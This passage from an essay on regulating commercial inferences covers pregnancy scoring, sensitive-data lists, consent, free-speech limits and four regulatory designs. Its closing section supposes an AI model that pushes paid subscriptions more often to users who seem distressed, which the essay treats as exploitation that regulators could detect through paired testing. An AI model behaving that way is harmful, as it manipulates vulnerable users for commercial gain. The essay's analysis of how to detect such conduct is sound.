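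Therefore, law should attach to inferences.

Nobody cited here argues it in exactly this form, and some who accept most of the premises reject the conclusion.

### Sensitive facts from harmless-looking data

Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) describes two ways machine learning gets around people's control of their own data. It can draw insights from facts that seem innocuous or irrelevant, and it can apply a pattern found in many people's data to someone who was never in the data set. Target did both with its pregnancy scores. Solow-Niederman calls the result "information that might be about you".

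Mental states can also be inferred from other data. In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) point out that brain sensors are only one source of evidence about what someone thinks or feels. Eye tracking can show what holds a person's attention, and heart rate can show how aroused they are. If a headset also records what the wearer is looking at, a company can link a reaction to its cause. They cite research that predicted sexual orientation, drug use and mental health conditions from such signals.

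They also read the privacy policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, virtual or augmented reality headsets, and fitness wearables. All the brain-interface and fitness companies said they collected this kind of data in at least some circumstances. Sixteen of the 17 policies also allowed the company to collect contextual data, such as location or app use.

Until recently, a company that wanted to infer something about a person usually needed a model built for that kind of data and that kind of conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* explains that large language models can take in many formats and connect details from different parts of someone's life. A firm without statisticians can now attempt the kind of inference that Target hired Andrew Pole to make.

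The best objection is that the inferences may not be "facts". Magee and colleagues call the predictions remarkably accurate, but accuracy in a study is weak evidence of accuracy for any particular wearer, and software's inferences about feelings match people's own reports poorly. If a watch's stress score is little better than a guess, it tells others little about the wearer, even though it is based on the wearer's heartbeat.

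This weakens the premise but does not refute it. Purchases do provide evidence of pregnancy, and a company may act on an inaccurate stress score as readily as on an accurate one. A more accurate premise would be that software can draw sensitive conclusions, some of them true, from data that looks harmless.

### A list that misses too much or covers everything

How easily a shopping receipt reveals someone's health depends on who holds it. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Sensitive-by-distance*, describe this with two variables. Intrinsic sensitiveness is what the data reveal directly, and it does not change. Computational distance is how much work it would take to infer a fact about someone's health from the data. It depends on the technology of the time, the other data available, the law's limits on processing, and the money and staff a particular company can devote to the task.

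In *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, Quinn and Malgieri (2022) give examples of how easily different data can reveal someone's health. A diagnosis is sensitive on its face. A record of what someone eats every day is not, but one can easily infer their health status from it. Inferring it from the hours they spend on social media is harder. A corner shop would struggle to infer pregnancy from a receipt for unscented lotion, but a chain with a baby registry could do so easily.

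These distances keep shrinking as computers improve and more data become available to combine. If a legislature lists only data that are sensitive on their face, companies can therefore use other data as proxies. Quinn and Malgieri imagine a company that discovers that owners of yellow cars are somewhat more likely to buy products popular with gay people. It can aim advertisements at yellow-car owners without ever processing data about sexual orientation. The correlation may be far too weak to support a conclusion about any one driver but still make it profitable to advertise to a million of them.

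The legislature can instead cover all data closely linked to a sensitive fact, as the GDPR largely does. Quinn and Malgieri warn that this devalues the protection. Companies that process special category data on a large scale must assess the risks and appoint a data protection officer. These duties have some effect while they apply to few data sets. If nearly every large data set qualifies, companies will have software fill in the assessments. Quinn and Malgieri think consent for health data has already been devalued in a similar way, since it once often meant signing a form and now often means clicking on a pop-up.

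Even finding out whether the rule applies is burdensome, because a company has to consider what its data might reveal in combination with whatever is available online, using methods it may not own. CIPL (2025), an industry-backed think tank, criticises rules based on categories and cites search engines as an example, because they organise other people's web pages without picking out the personal data in them. Despite that difficulty, the CJEU held in *GC and Others*, which Quinn and Malgieri quote, that a general exemption for search engines would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive data enhanced protection.

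The debate over brain data shows how a list of protected data grows. The article *Mental privacy* defends special rules for neural data because they reflect subconscious and involuntary activity. Magee and colleagues reply, in effect, that a heartbeat can be just as revealing, and they would protect all biometric and sensor data that could be used to infer a mental state. They admit that this is broad and expect regulators to settle doubtful cases through guidance. There would be many such cases, since a phone's motion sensor records how its owner walks, and a slow walk may be a sign of low mood. *Mental privacy* itself argues that if thought is inviolable, so are the data from which others can infer it. Taken literally, that argument would protect a diary, a playlist and most conversations.

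Definitions that depend on use, such as Nevada's, avoid both outcomes. They protect a lotion receipt only when the holder is using it to detect pregnancy. Quinn and Malgieri would combine a test of purpose with a test of what the data could foreseeably reveal. The premise therefore holds for lists that classify inputs by content alone, but not for rules that also consider how the holder uses them. Rules that consider use, however, are already partly rules about inferences.

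### The observant stranger

Whether drawing a conclusion about someone is wrong in itself or only because of its consequences is a moral question, and it is easier to think about in cases that don't involve computers.

A woman on a train turns down a glass of wine, eats dry crackers and rests a hand on her stomach. A stranger notices and correctly concludes that she is pregnant. He says nothing and gets off at the next stop.

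Most people would probably say that he has done nothing wrong. He used only what she let the whole carriage see, and he could hardly help drawing the conclusion, so a duty not to draw it would require him to stop thinking. If they are right, reaching a correct conclusion from lawfully known facts does not by itself violate privacy, and any wrong must be in what the stranger does next, such as telling her manager.

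The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson gave a reason to doubt this in 2019. They argued that people who deliberately make some information public do not thereby give up their right to privacy over everything others can infer from it. The woman chose to let people see her refuse the wine, but she did not choose to announce a pregnancy. The same applies to the customer in the shop, who shows the cashier only her basket.

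Pointing an X-ray device at a private safe to learn what is inside would violate the owner's privacy. Lauritz Munch, another philosopher, argued in 2021 that there is no necessary moral difference if a predictive model reveals the same contents about as reliably. He was answering the objection that an inference from statistics is only a guess, unlike reading a person's letters. His comparison makes accuracy relevant to privacy itself. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time resembles the X-ray device, while the shop's 0.7 is weaker evidence, more like hearing something rattle inside the safe.

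Munch's example does not quite settle the case on the train. Whoever uses the X-ray device has to aim it, and perhaps the aiming is what wrongs the owner, but the stranger on the train did not aim anything.

Suppose instead that he takes the same train every day for a month to watch her, and writes down what she eats. Or suppose he studies all 400 passengers and records in a notebook who is pregnant, who drinks and who seems depressed. He based the notebook only on things he was allowed to see, but many people would object to it even if he never showed it to anyone.

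He has now set out to discover private facts, kept a record of them and done it to everyone. The shop does all of this. Its model exists to find pregnant customers, and the shop stores their scores. So the innocent stranger is a poor guide to commercial inference, and Rumbold and Wilson's view is much more persuasive when someone records inferences in a notebook than when he draws one from a glance. The law can also act on this difference, because it can regulate the building of a model but not what a person happens to notice.

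This supports a qualified version of the premise. Systematically trying to work out private facts about people can wrong them before anyone uses the results, but idly drawing a conclusion about them does not.

The qualification also leaves room for inferences that people welcome. If a train passenger notices a drooping face and slurred speech and concludes that the man opposite is having a stroke, nobody objects on privacy grounds. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of Solow-Niederman's article, Ohm (2021) writes that inference can be harm but can also be science, and that it is hard to prevent one while permitting the other. Aggarwal (2024) worries that protecting people against inferences as such would sacrifice benefits that nobody can yet predict, and would rather the law focus on harmful uses. That concern is strongest for medical research and weakest for lists of pregnant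 shoppers.

### When the stranger is wrong

The woman on the train may just have a stomach bug. In that case the stranger has learned nothing private about her, and if privacy is control over true facts about oneself, she has lost no privacy. If he tells her colleagues that she is pregnant, he wrongs her, but in a way that looks more like defamation than spying.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, counted conclusions about someone's health as health data regardless of whether they were accurate or legitimate, in a passage that Quinn and Malgieri quote.

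There is good reason to treat false conclusions as a matter of privacy too, because people often have to correct them by revealing true facts that nobody was entitled to ask for. A worker whose manager wrongly believes she is pregnant may have to explain that a new medicine made her sick, and then say what the medicine is for. A user wrongly labelled as depressed may have to produce a doctor's letter.

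Everyone a model scores is also a target of the inference. The shop was trying to find out whether each customer was pregnant, and a customer can object to that attempt even if the shop got her wrong, just as a householder can object to a burglar who found the safe empty. The woman has a much weaker complaint against a stranger who idly forms a false belief about her and never acts on it or repeats it. She might resent the belief, particularly if it rests on prejudice, but it is hard to see what a law could do about it.

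### Consent to an unforeseen conclusion

A customer who uses a loyalty card knows that the shop will record her groceries. She probably doesn't know that lotion and mineral supplements suggest pregnancy, so she wouldn't think to pay cash for them. The woman on the train could more easily have avoided the inference, because most people know what refusing wine may suggest. She could have accepted the glass and left it full.

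*Harm and Power in the Information Economy* (2024), a Cambridge University Press post about the book *The Privacy Fallacy*, compares personal data to pieces of a jigsaw. We may know which pieces we handed over, but we don't see the picture a company has put together from them. Malgieri and Comandé call this a loss of "legibility".

Privacy policies do little to tell customers what companies may infer about them. Magee and colleagues found that the headset maker HTC listed "to understand you and your preferences" among its purposes, and they note that a company could read this as permission to decode mental states. A customer who clicked "agree" probably expected something more like film recommendations.

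A defender of consent can answer that people often agree to things without foreseeing every result, as patients do before an operation. If the problem is vague wording, consent requests can ask better questions. Magee and colleagues want people to give explicit consent for each use and to be able to change it at any time. Washington already requires consent before most health inferences.

Better questions help when the company knows what it wants to infer, but not when it is looking for patterns it has not found yet, because it cannot describe a conclusion nobody has thought of.

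Rules about raw inputs also do nothing about inferences drawn from other people's data. Target could score women outside its baby registry because of what other women had disclosed, so one shopper's refusal would not have stopped the model from working. This is the strongest part of Solow-Niederman's case against individual control, and it leads her to look beyond consent to the relationships between the organisations that collect data, those that process it and the people affected. Malgieri and Comandé have more faith in existing GDPR rights, such as individuals' access to their data and to the logic behind automated decisions.

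The premise that people cannot foresee inferences therefore holds, but it also creates a difficulty for the conclusion, because a law that applies to inferences cannot then rely mainly on consent.

### Solove's different conclusion

Solove accepts nearly all of the first two premises and states them more strongly. He finds the categories of sensitive data arbitrary, with no coherent theory behind them and boundaries too blurry to use. He compares personal data to a tapestry whose strands nobody can separate. With modern machine learning, sensitive matters can be inferred from most ordinary data, and many privacy laws treat data that allow such inferences as sensitive too. Nearly all personal data can then count as sensitive, which would mean most organisations are already breaking the law.

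He thinks the mistake is choosing rules according to the nature of the data. He therefore does not conclude that the law should protect inferences instead, since an inference is also data. The same label, "pregnant", is useful in a midwife's notes, a nuisance on a mailing list for coupons and dangerous in a file on candidates for promotion. A list of protected inferences would be as arbitrary as a list of protected inputs. The GDPR's list, for example, includes trade union membership but not being desperate for money, which a lender could use to do a great deal of harm.

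A rule about inferences can also miss systems that never make one. A shop could train a model directly on who clicks on nappy advertisements and would send the same coupons to much the same women, without estimating anyone's chance of being pregnant. BetterHelp had Facebook find people who resembled its clients, and neither company needed to specify how they were similar. Under Solove's approach, legal protections would be proportionate to the harm to those people and the risk of it.

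This is a strong objection to any law that only replaces one list with another. Its weakness is that harm from inferences is hard to prove and often comes late. The FTC and consumers suing under Washington's health data act would both struggle to prove harm from a coupon. Risk is easier to act on because nobody has to wait for an injury, but someone has to estimate the risk, and the company would usually do so first. A fixed category at least lets a clinic or a shop know its duties in advance.

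European legislators may not be free to follow Solove anyway. Quinn and Malgieri read *Z v. Finland*, a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, as requiring special legal protection for data such as health records, in addition to the general rules. If they are right, legislators could narrow the GDPR's list of sensitive data but not abolish it.

Solove objects to deciding "solely" by the data, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The kind of information can remain evidence of risk even if it no longer determines how the law treats it. Nobody could assess the risk of a leak, for example, without knowing whether the file contained HIV results or shoe sizes. Solove's proposal also covers the collection and transfer of data, not just their use, so it does not support the idea that the law should stop regulating inputs.

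### What input rules do well

Collection is much easier to detect than inference. Anyone with the right tools can see what data a website sends to other companies and count the cookies it places, as in the Healthline case. Inference happens on a company's own servers, and the only sign of it may be that a customer sees more advertisements for prams. Target hid that sign by mixing advertisements for baby products with advertisements for unrelated goods such as lawn mowers.

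Regulators can demand to see a company's software, as the Hungarian authority's investigation of Budapest Bank shows, but first they need a reason to look. They may then have to establish what the company was trying to find out. Quinn and Malgieri think this may be the greatest weakness of rules based on purpose.

Data that nobody collects cannot be stolen, sold or analysed. Justin Brookman and G. S. Hans describe surveillance as "a De Facto Privacy Harm" in the title of their paper in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection* (2013). The case for that view has grown stronger as models have improved, because a recording that reveals little today may reveal a great deal when analysed with the software of 2030. A rule about inferences applies only once somebody draws one, so a company could store everything until then. A limit on collection would stop the business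 that Quinn and Malgieri describe from gathering behavioural data in the hope that future methods will extract health information from them.

Magee and colleagues sometimes prefer a company to hold the inference rather than the input, because raw sensor readings can support many conclusions unrelated to the reason for collecting them, whereas a single stress score supports few. They suggest processing the readings on the user's device, and give the example of Apple's Vision Pro headset, which collects what the wearer selects but not what the wearer only looks at. In the sale of Character.AI, deleting the company's risk scores would likewise achieve little if the buyer received the chats and could score them again.

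Yet Farahany and Ienca also criticize laws that cover only raw inputs. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, they fear that neural data laws protect the recordings but leave companies free to combine neural information with other data and sell what they infer, for instance about someone's mental health. The two positions are consistent, because limiting the data a company holds reduces the inferences it can draw, and a separate rule can govern those it still draws.

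How much an input rule can achieve depends on whether the service needs the input. An employer can interview a candidate without recording her face, and a call centre can settle a complaint without measuring anyone's tone of voice, so banning those measurements would prevent the inference with little disruption to either. But a shop has to know what it is selling, and a chatbot has to read a message to answer it. The law can require them to delete such data sooner or keep it for only one purpose, but it cannot stop them from having it. Any effective limit on the pregnancy score or the label of suicidal intent therefore has to govern what the company does with information it already holds.

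## Four ways to regulate inferences

Lawmakers have at least four ways to regulate what companies do with information they already hold. They can classify certain inferences as sensitive data, require companies to justify an inference before using it, ban inferences in certain settings, or restrict harmful uses of a conclusion no matter how someone reached it.

| Design | Rule | Who has to prove what | Remedy |
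|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-data rule | No listed inference without consent or another exception | Regulator: the inference is on the list. Company: an exception applies | Deletion, order to stop, fine |
| Justification rule | No high-risk inference at scale until the company has justified it | Company: the inference is acceptable, relevant and reliable | A right to challenge the inference |
| Setting ban | No inferences of a certain type in, for example, workplaces | Regulator: the software draws them there. Company: an exception applies | Order to stop, fine |
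| Harmful-use rule | No use of the conclusion to cause certain harms | Regulator or injured person: the use and the harm | Compensation, reversal of the decision |

The GDPR and Washington's health data act treat health inferences as sensitive data. The AI Act bans inferring emotions in a particular setting, the workplace. Utah restricts a particular use by limiting advertising to users of mental-health chatbots. A rule requiring inferences to be justified exists mainly as an academic proposal.

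### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because European law gives people little control over them. They argue that the level of protection should depend mainly on how a company uses data and what effect that has, and only secondarily on where the data came from.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right would cover only "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is very likely to do so in the future. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and a company uses it for an important decision. A decision is important if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, as in Article 22 of the GDPR. Unlike Article 22, the right would also apply when a human takes part in the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt considered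 requiring both conditions but thought this might set the threshold too high.

The nervousness score in the interview would be high-risk because it is hard to verify and helps to decide who gets a job. Before using such scores widely, the company would have to explain three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, such as why it may judge candidates by their faces
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, such as why nervousness in an interview matters for the job
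- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

An inference is acceptable only if the damage to privacy or reputation is proportionate to the expected benefit. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that inferring an addiction to gambling or alcohol in order to target advertisements may harm the person. They don't accept that a practice is justified just because people have come to expect it. They also don't want companies to judge proportionality on their own, and suggest including it in the GDPR's impact assessments if someone outside the company reviews them properly.

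The company would have to tell people what it intends to infer, how far it relies on proxies for sensitive traits, and whether it uses any counterintuitive links, such as one between how someone clicks and their creditworthiness. The right would also cover inferences the company buys from others. The duties would begin only when a company deploys its method "at scale", so that it could first experiment and gather the evidence it needs. A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute calls for minimum testing standards before and after deployment.

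A person could then challenge an inference as inaccurate, irrelevant or unreasonable, and supply further information. If the inference can be verified, for example that Jessie owns her home, Wachter and Mittelstadt expect the company to correct any error, because both sides want accurate data. If it is a prediction, for example that Jade will default on a loan within five years, Jade can only try to persuade the company. The proposal lets the company form its own judgement, so it need not change the inference or the decision.

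Wachter and Mittelstadt found a precedent in German credit scoring. From 2010, section 28b of Germany's data protection act required scientifically sound methods, relevant data and lawful sources. It also forbade scores based only on a person's address and required lenders to tell people if they used the address. Germany replaced the section in 2018 with similar conditions. A German court doubted that these were compatible with the GDPR when it referred *SCHUFA Holding* to the CJEU.

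### How much a challenge can achieve

Although the proposal sets strict requirements for what a company must do beforehand, it is lenient about what happens when someone objects. The candidate in the interview could read the justification, explain that she was concentrating, and still receive the same score and rejection.

Research on the GDPR's existing right to correction suggests that people would struggle to prove an inference wrong. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, conclude from European case law that people must offer objectively verifiable evidence for the data they want to substitute. Such evidence is easy to provide for a date of birth but not for an emotion, or for a prediction about something that hasn't happened yet. Companies also often withhold inferences as trade secrets when people ask for access.

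The legal scholars Matsumi and Solove, cited by Häuselmann and Custers, think accuracy is the wrong test for predictions. A prediction that Jade will default is neither true nor false today, so they would ask whether using it is fair. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy in data protection law already depends on the purpose, and that the main problem is that nobody has specified how accurate an inference must be. Either view supports requiring a justification in advance, because a company can test its error rate across thousands of people, while Jade has only her own case.

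A system that relied on individuals to challenge inferences would help few people. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove argues that lawmakers often expect individual privacy rights to do far more than they can. The justification rule would therefore work best if a regulator could reject a poor justification without waiting for a complaint. The rule would still need a clearer definition of "normatively acceptable". Wachter and Mittelstadt, who use the phrase, leave much of its meaning to debate in each sector, so a company could not tell from their proposal alone whether an inference would meet the standard.

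Some laws already contain parts of the idea. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions. California requires risk assessments for some inferences about workers, and the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are. None of these rules both requires a company to establish in advance that its inference is reasonable and lets the person concerned challenge it.

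### The shop and the chat under each design

| Design | Shop sends baby coupons | The customer is not pregnant | Chatbot shows a hotline number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-data rule | Unlawful without explicit consent | Same protection | Needs consent or another exception |
| Justification rule | Probably unjustified | She can have the entry corrected | Probably justified |
| Setting ban | Lawful unless the ban covers shops | No remedy | Lawful unless the ban covers chatbots |
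| Harmful-use rule | Probably lawful | Remedy only if harm follows | Lawful |

The retailer's pregnancy score is high-risk under the justification rule because it invades privacy, even though sending a coupon is not an important decision. The retailer could probably show that buying lotion and supplements predicts pregnancy. It would find it harder to show that selling more nappies justifies inferring a pregnancy that a customer may not have told her family about. Under a sensitive-data rule, by contrast, the retailer could score any customer who agreed, however slight the benefit.

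Suppose a shop wrongly scores a customer as pregnant. Under the justification rule, she can correct an entry that reads "pregnant", because pregnancy is verifiable, but she has to tell the shop about her body to do so. If the entry reads "0.7", the shop can answer that it expected to be wrong about 30 of every 100 customers with that score. Deletion under a sensitive-data rule would spare her that argument. A harmful-use rule would not stop the shop from sending her a coupon, but it would protect her if her employer bought the score and passed her over for promotion, provided legislators extended the rule to people whom an employer wrongly believes to be pregnant.

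Suppose the classifier in the chat is right about one user, and the hotline number leads her to call for help. The harmful-use rule would not prevent this. A sensitive-data rule might, if she had refused consent at sign-up and no law authorised the check. A setting ban could be even worse, because if Illinois extended its rule for therapists to chatbots, the operator could not look for suicidal intent at all unless legislators added an exception for emergencies.

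Under the justification rule, the same label can also justify one response but not another. When suicidal intent is rare, most flags are wrong even if the classifier is fairly good. An operator could justify showing a hotline number on such weak evidence, but could hardly justify sending the police to everyone it flags. A sensitive-data rule is less suited to making this distinction because it depends mainly on whether the user consented.

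The harmful-use rule's weakness in the chat is that it would let the operator keep the label for years and would apply only once an insurer or a new owner used it against the user. By then she may not be able to trace the harm to the label.

### Free speech in the United States

An American law on inferences must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy*, published by the Technology Liberation Front in March 2011, opposed such laws on free speech grounds. It cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who had described information privacy as a right to stop people from speaking about you. It also questioned whether anyone could write a clear standard for which inferences to allow.

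Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data miners turned these into reports on doctors' behaviour, and drug companies used the reports to plan sales visits. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records or letting anyone use them for marketing without the doctor's consent, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing. The Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

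The Court struck down Vermont's law because it let almost anyone use the records except marketers, whose message the state disliked. A law that allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does, would be "quite a different case". The judgment also says that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", which appears to rule out regulating inferences, since a pregnancy score is information that a retailer has created. But the Court added that it could decide the case even if the records were a mere commodity.

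This can make narrow rules harder to defend than broad ones. A statute that forbade retailers to use pregnancy scores for advertising but allowed other uses would resemble Vermont's, while one requiring consent for nearly every use would look more like HIPAA. A harmful-use rule is easier to defend if it targets conduct, such as firing a woman because software scored her as pregnant. The Court accepted that a ban on race-based hiring, which also targets conduct, may restrict what an employer puts on a sign.

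The campaign group EPIC reads the judgment more narrowly. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), a brief supporting a New Jersey privacy law, EPIC argued that *Sorrell* subjects only viewpoint-discriminatory restrictions to First Amendment scrutiny, and that commercial disclosure of personal data deserves intermediate scrutiny at most. That reading of *Sorrell* is possible but generous, since the Court repeatedly objected to burdens based on content and speaker and treated viewpoint discrimination as making them worse.

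Lower courts disagree about such laws. The New Jersey law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers block disclosure of their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers, survived a challenge from a political fundraising company in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026). A federal court had struck down West Virginia's version in August 2025 under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test (Davey, Raether and colleagues, *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional*). People-search companies have since sued over a Connecticut law that lets consumers delete online profiles containing their personal information (Law360, *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*). These cases mostly concern facts that companies publish or pass on. A score that never leaves the retailer's servers is further from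 ordinary speech, though *Sorrell*'s sentence about creating information weakens that distinction.

Two rulings on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a children's privacy law, are directly relevant to how rules on inferences should be designed. The act required businesses to assess in writing each feature that children were likely to use, including whether it might expose them to harmful content, and then to write a plan to reduce the risk, according to the digital rights group EFF. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement because it likely violated the First Amendment. A duty to justify inferences would also require companies to produce written statements. Error rates are factual and require no opinion about anyone's speech, but to explain why an inference is "normatively acceptable", a company must take a position on a contested question, so that requirement is more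 exposed to the same objection. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* stresses that privacy rules that do not depend on content often survive.

The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) then considered two of the act's limits on using data. One forbade uses that a business had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. According to Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026), the other restricted profiling unless, among other conditions, it was necessary for the service or in children's best interest. The court kept both on hold solely because they did not make clear what they prohibited. The lower court had thought the free-speech challenge to these limits unlikely to succeed.

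Harmful-use rules could face the same problem, because they need some definition of harm. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could remove the vague words and keep the limits. The legal scholar Cofone wants tort-like liability for privacy harms, as Aggarwal describes. According to a 2024 Balkinization review of his book, he argues more broadly that courts already decide whether conduct is "reasonable" or "highly offensive" without a precise definition. His argument is stronger for compensation after the event than for a statute that fines thousands of businesses, which need to know in advance what to avoid. A list of forbidden uses, such as dismissal or refusing insurance, would avoid most of the vagueness but would miss any harms not on the list.

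### Trade secrets, proof and useful detection

Companies can object that a justification would reveal how their models work. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think the directive covers inferences as well as algorithms. In 2014 the EU's data protection supervisor asked for the directive to explicitly safeguard people's right to see and correct their data, but legislators put the safeguard only in the preamble.

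The objection is strongest against publishing a model and much weaker against telling a customer that the shop estimates pregnancy from her purchases. A company could give the public a short description and give a regulator the test results. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already provides a similar procedure for disputed secrets.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to prove that a company drew an inference. The sensitive-data rule partly avoids this problem in Europe, because the CJEU considers what data can reveal. The other designs usually require evidence of what the software did. Regulators could gather some of this evidence without access to the company's systems by opening several hundred pairs of loyalty accounts and buying the same groceries on both accounts in each pair, but adding lotion and supplements on only one. If the accounts with the added products received far more nappy coupons,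 the retailer would need to explain the difference. Comparing hundreds of mailings would reveal this pattern even if the retailer mixed in unrelated advertisements, such as for lawn mowers, to hide the targeting from individual customers.

Such a test would not establish that the retailer estimated pregnancy, since its model might only predict who buys nappies. A law could then shift the burden of proof to the retailer and require it to produce the model's documentation. Whether the retailer estimated pregnancy may not matter under a harmful-use rule, because the difference in treatment can cause the harm even if it didn't.

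The remaining objection is that regulation will prevent inferences that help people. *Sorrell* observes that in medicine and public health "information can save lives". Wachter and Mittelstadt accept much of this objection. They reject giving people a veto over building models, because of the public and commercial interests at stake, and their "at scale" limit leaves room for research. A small clinic or charity might still abandon a useful tool because it could not afford the testing. Regulators could publish a standard justification for common uses such as crisis referrals, so each operator would have to test only its own error rate.

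### An inference that nobody records

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose AI assistant to shorten an email to her manager. Her messages are curt, and she mentions that she has not slept since Sunday. The assistant replies more gently than usual and offers to do the whole task for her. The company has not run a classifier on her messages or stored a label describing her state.

Whether the assistant has made an inference depends on what counts as one. If an inference has to be a stored conclusion, the assistant has made none. If it can be a pattern inside the model, the answer is uncertain, because most of the evidence that language models represent their users concerns demographic traits. Under a third, behavioural test, the assistant has made an inference if it would have replied differently to the same request from someone who seemed calm. Here it would have, so the model has responded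 to something it worked out, or at least to cues that stand in for it.

The behavioural test best suits a harmful-use rule, because the effect on the user doesn't depend on whether anyone recorded that the user was distressed. It is far too broad for a sensitive-data rule. An assistant would need explicit consent to be tactful, even though a model may soften its tone only because gentle replies followed sad messages in its training data.

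Under the GDPR, the user's messages may be health data, and so may the reply if it says that she sounds exhausted. In that case the company has recorded its conclusion in the chat log, and she can ask to see it. The Commission reads the AI Act's emotion rules as not covering typed text. They might apply if she had spoken, but it is unclear whether a system that adjusts to a tired voice has inferring emotions as one of its purposes.

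According to Tech Policy Press, recent US federal privacy proposals cover inferred data but still rely on an identifiable piece of information that someone can see, correct or delete. It therefore suggests regulating models' capabilities as well, with enforceable impact assessments.

A regulator could inspect several things even without a label. It could read the company's instructions to the model and its guidance to the people who rated replies during training, either of which might have led the model to look for distress. It could check whether other systems, such as a memory feature, keep a summary of the conversation. It could also run the model on thousands of paired requests that differ only in how upset the user seems. If the assistant recommended a paid subscription in 12 per cent of the distressed versions and 4 per cent of the calm ones, the regulator would have good evidence of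 exploitation without having to establish what the model had inferred.

Researchers could also use probes to look for a signal inside the model that tracks distress. The model might not use that signal, so they would have to change it and see whether the reply changed too. None of this would establish with certainty what happened in one past conversation, because models often answer the same message differently and companies frequently replace their models.

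Legislators could close that gap by requiring the company to log every such adjustment, so that users could see and challenge it. But the log would be a new record of when each user was distressed, which a hacker could steal or a bankrupt company could sell. Testing with invented users avoids creating that record, but it doesn't let a real user find out what the assistant inferred about her on a given day.
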